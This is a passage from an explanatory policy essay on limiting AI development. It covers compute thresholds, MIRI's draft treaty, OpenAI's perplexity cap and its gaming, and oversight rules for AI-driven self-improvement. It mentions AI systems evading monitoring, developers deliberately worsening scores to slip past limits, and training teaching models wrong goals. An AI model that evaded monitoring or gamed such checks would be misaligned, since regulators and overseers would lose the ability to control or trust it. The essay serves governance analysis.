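A small secret cluster of 16 H100s running at half speed would need 40 years to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. After two years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in 13 months.

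The limit could also weaken at an increasing rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that improving algorithms is largely intellectual work, which AI may automate relatively early. Recursive self-improvement would then erode the limit that governments had adopted to prevent it.

A developer can also get around a compute limit by running a finished model for longer on each problem or having it make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in a system that uses these methods. The AI Act's threshold doesn't count the computing a model does after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another way around the limit, distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.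 It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute.

A threshold based on training compute can miss advanced models. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Some took considerably fewer. A revoked American executive order had set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed those models.

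McCandlish also said that relying on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks the company trains its models more efficiently. Another weakness of compute limits, then, is that if two models are equally capable, the limits may cover only the one that was trained less efficiently.

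backslashN (2026) was more pessimistic, worrying in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or already are. Another user replied that a claim about "most" models doesn't rule out that the strongest ones used more than 10²⁶ operations. The figures also don't show that MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would fail today, since a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds it fiftyfold. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year, in about two and a half years 10²⁴ operations will be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁶ now.

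### Restricting research methods

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues think restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

They worry mainly about steady progress, which they put at threefold a year, but also about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh, or around two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a compute cap would hardly affect it.

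A cap on compute would by itself slow some of this research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But some ideas take little compute to test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing AdamW, a widely used method of adjusting a model during training, took about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could perform that many operations in under 40 minutes.

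The draft restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. It also creates a whitelist of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations may use only those techniques. Technique-based bans usually leave anything new legal until it is banned, as happened with the drug naphyrone in Britain. The whitelist avoids this weakness by forbidding new techniques until the treaty's technical body approves them.

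This approach also forbids harmless ideas and gives researchers less warning. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research for up to thirty days. A doctoral student might find that work she legally began the day before is now banned. Some delay between the change and any punishment would make this fairer without weakening the treaty much.

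Enforcement would also be more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate becomes less reassuring as AI systems acquire the same skills, because inspectors may not know what an agent on a private server has been working on.

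The draft's definition of frontier methods also leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. A team could therefore make a permitted model much better at research by giving it better instructions and tools. Scher and colleagues write more generally that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures than their draft contains.

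### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI has proposed a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 22 November, its chief scientist published the company's perplexity figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next piece, such as a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction,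 so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". But OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It wants common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, and says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

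Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit still covers a model when a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good predictor with a sixth of the operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who makes this point but is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but should not be the basis for a limit. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for success. Loss measures only pretraining.

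The main example in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) uses Anthropic's composite score for overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If this holds elsewhere, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so two years of improvement would take nearly four. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially once a cap pushes those companies to put all their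 effort into the second stage.

Kaplan expects that shift and thinks it would be dangerous because reinforcement learning is more likely to teach a model the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Kaplan also worries that laboratories could use the time to find better ways of training.

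His remaining objection is that a developer could easily game perplexity by changing the training so that the score gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a crude example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, even though the model could still be an excellent programmer.

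Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. An auditor would notice the missing Z. The auditor could also read the training data and code to look for subtler tricks, or briefly retrain the model to reveal abilities the developer had hidden. They concede that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that switches from predicting one word at a time to predicting several, and they would amend the standard as these cases arose.

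Larsen and colleagues are more concerned about discoveries that companies make but can't use yet. If algorithms improved sixfold a year under a two-year cap, a company could apply a 36-fold gain as soon as the cap ended, and anyone who stole the algorithms could apply it sooner. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms, which brings their preferred version closer to MIRI's draft. Even without limits on research, they think the benefit of the extra time probably outweighs the harm from the later jump.

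### What a proxy can and can't do

Compute and perplexity are proxies that a regulator can measure in place of the danger itself, and their defenders accept that they are imprecise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute as an objective, measurable input that lets regulators step in early. A developer has to plan how many chips it will use and for how long, so an inspector can check the plan before training starts. Perplexity is available during training because it is computed from the loss, which the training process already calculates. Regulators can test a finished model's ability to do research only after training ends.

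Defenders also reply that regulators can tighten a threshold as it becomes outdated. The Commission can change the AI Act's figure by delegated act, without a new law. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body change its figures immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would let an international agency lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms.

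The power to lower the threshold solves this problem only if regulators use it. With sixfold gains, the EU would have to divide its threshold by six every year to keep covering the same abilities, and in September 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. Each cut also brings more university laboratories and small companies under the rules. *The Closing Window* warns that if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably no longer work.

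The most persuasive reply is that a proxy only needs to trigger scrutiny. Under the AI Act, mistakenly flagging a harmless model that exceeds 10²⁵ operations is tolerable because its provider only has to do some paperwork and testing. The same mistake under MIRI's draft would stop the project. A proxy that triggers scrutiny can therefore be set low enough to catch most dangerous models, much as the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention guide inspections without defining the ban.

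But scrutiny helps only if inspectors can recognise danger. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, so they want a hard limit. Someone who trusts safety tests more would let a model that passes them go ahead. Better compute calculations won't resolve the disagreement about thresholds, because it is largely about how good the tests are.

Besides loss, Kaplan suggests measuring how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all of these together. The last measure is the closest to the function that the September statement would limit.

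### Separating AI-assisted research from self-improvement

AI already assists research at every leading AI laboratory. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports OpenAI's view that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. Banning all use of AI in AI research would shut down the industry, but a ban on only fully automatic self-improvement would be easy to avoid, because a company could keep one employee in the process in a nominal role.

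Suppose a researcher is working on her company's next model. She might use AI in any of these ways:

- She asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the program that will train the model.
- She chooses 200 experiments, and agents run them overnight.
- Agents choose the experiments, run them and write the training program. She reads a two-page summary and approves the training run.
- Agents start the training run themselves, and the new model takes over their work.

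Hardly anyone would forbid the bug fix, and all supporters of a red line would forbid agents from starting the run themselves. It is harder to decide whether to forbid the summary.

The share of AI research done by AI would be a poor basis for a legal limit because it doesn't track the danger well. Suppose a new model takes 100 weeks of work, done one task after another, and AI finishes any task it takes over almost instantly. If AI takes over 90 weeks of the work, the project takes about 10 weeks, which is ten times faster. If it takes over 99, the project takes about one week, which is a hundred times faster. The first 50 percentage points only double the speed, while the rise from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Yet a company could report that AI did 90% of its research one year and 99% the next, and the change would look small.

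Limiting the speed of progress avoids this problem but could also restrict advances made by people. Epoch AI, a research group, uses data on models' abilities and training compute to estimate how much of their improvement came from better software. These estimates can show that software is improving faster, but not whether people or AI systems are responsible. A regulator could limit the speed regardless of who is responsible, but the rule would then apply even when the speedup came from an exceptional human idea, such as the transformer.

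Human approval is the most common test. The Beijing statement of 2024 and the Global Call's example both refer to it, and Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, similarly opposes systems designed so that they can "autonomously self-improve". Approval is easy to record, but it can easily become a formality, since someone who approves 400 changes a day has probably not understood them.

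A better rule would test the oversight. It could bar developers from letting AI systems design and train a more capable successor unless people who understood the main changes, and were free to refuse, had approved the run. Inspectors could plant a few harmful changes among the real ones and see how many the reviewers caught. The researcher could still let AI fix her bug and run her experiments overnight, but she could approve the training run from a two-page summary only if she could spot a planted fault from it. Inspectors could use compute and perplexity to help choose which runs to examine.

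This rule would become more restrictive as AI systems got better at research, because people would find the systems' changes harder to understand. At some point the reviewers would fail the inspectors' tests, and the company would have to slow its research to a pace the reviewers could follow. Companies would object that a rival abroad faced no such rule. That is a good reason to negotiate the limit internationally, but a weaker reason to let research continue when nobody at the company can follow it.
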